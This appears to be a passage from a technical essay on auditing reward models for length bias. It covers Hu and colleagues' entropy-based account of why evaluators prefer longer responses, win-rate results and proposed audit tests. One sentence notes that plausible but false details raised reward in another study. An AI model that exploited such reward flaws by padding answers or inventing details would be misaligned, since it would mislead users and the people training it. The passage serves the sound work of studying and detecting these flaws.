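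For factual questions, correctness should take priority over agreement among people. For tone and format, the best standard is the judgement of the people who will use the system, with enough raters per pair to show whether they agree. An LLM judge is useful when collecting those ratings would cost too much, provided the auditor has checked it against human ratings for the feature in question. Choosing the standard before seeing the results prevents the auditor from picking whichever one makes the reward model look best.

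### What people prefer when they prefer length

Hu and colleagues argue that length is the wrong thing to judge. They split the quality of a response, as an evaluator sees it, into two parts:

$$\text{quality} \propto \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}.$$

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length. On this view, evaluators prefer longer responses mainly because those responses contain more information.

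Their tests used GPT-4 both to write responses to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions and to judge them. Repeating a response three times adds length but no information, and the tripled version won less than half the time against the original. Responses full of broad, unrelated details also lost. When GPT-4 wrote detailed responses that covered every relevant aspect, they beat its ordinary ones 65.8% of the time, while concise responses won only 16.0% of the time. Human judges gave similar win rates of 61.6% and 10.8%.

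The 61.6% is much higher than the 33.7% of pairs in which people preferred the longer version in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Hu and colleagues asked for thorough coverage, while Bharadwaj and colleagues asked for more words and no other change. Both requests produced longer responses, but people usually preferred them only when the request was for thorough coverage.

More information doesn't always help either. GPT-4 also wrote responses in five length ranges, which the judge compared with its ordinary responses:

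| Average words | Entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

In the last row, entropy kept rising but the win rate fell. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, for example from inconsistency in very long responses. This explanation is hard to test because they don't measure desirability separately, so they can use it to explain any change in the win rate that entropy doesn't predict. Entropy also doesn't measure whether information is true. It would count the plausible but false details that raised the reward in the tests by Wang and colleagues as added information.

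Hu and colleagues also had ten reward models score GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed responses. All ten gave the detailed responses the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence of length bias, but by their own argument it doesn't show length bias, because the detailed responses contained more information and people preferred them too.

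Scoring the tripled responses would have been more informative. If a reward model scores three copies of a response pasted together higher than a single copy, it is almost certainly rewarding length itself. A lower score wouldn't rule out a length bias, because the model could be penalising the repetition while still rewarding length in other responses.

Under the formal definition, length is relevant when it stands in for information that isn't on the list, and it may become spurious once that information is added. An auditor can apply this by writing separate longer versions of an answer that add repetition, padding, correct facts or explanation, then comparing the reward for each with people's preferences. If the reward model rewards only the added facts and explanation, its preference for longer answers is not a fault, even if its scores correlate strongly with length.
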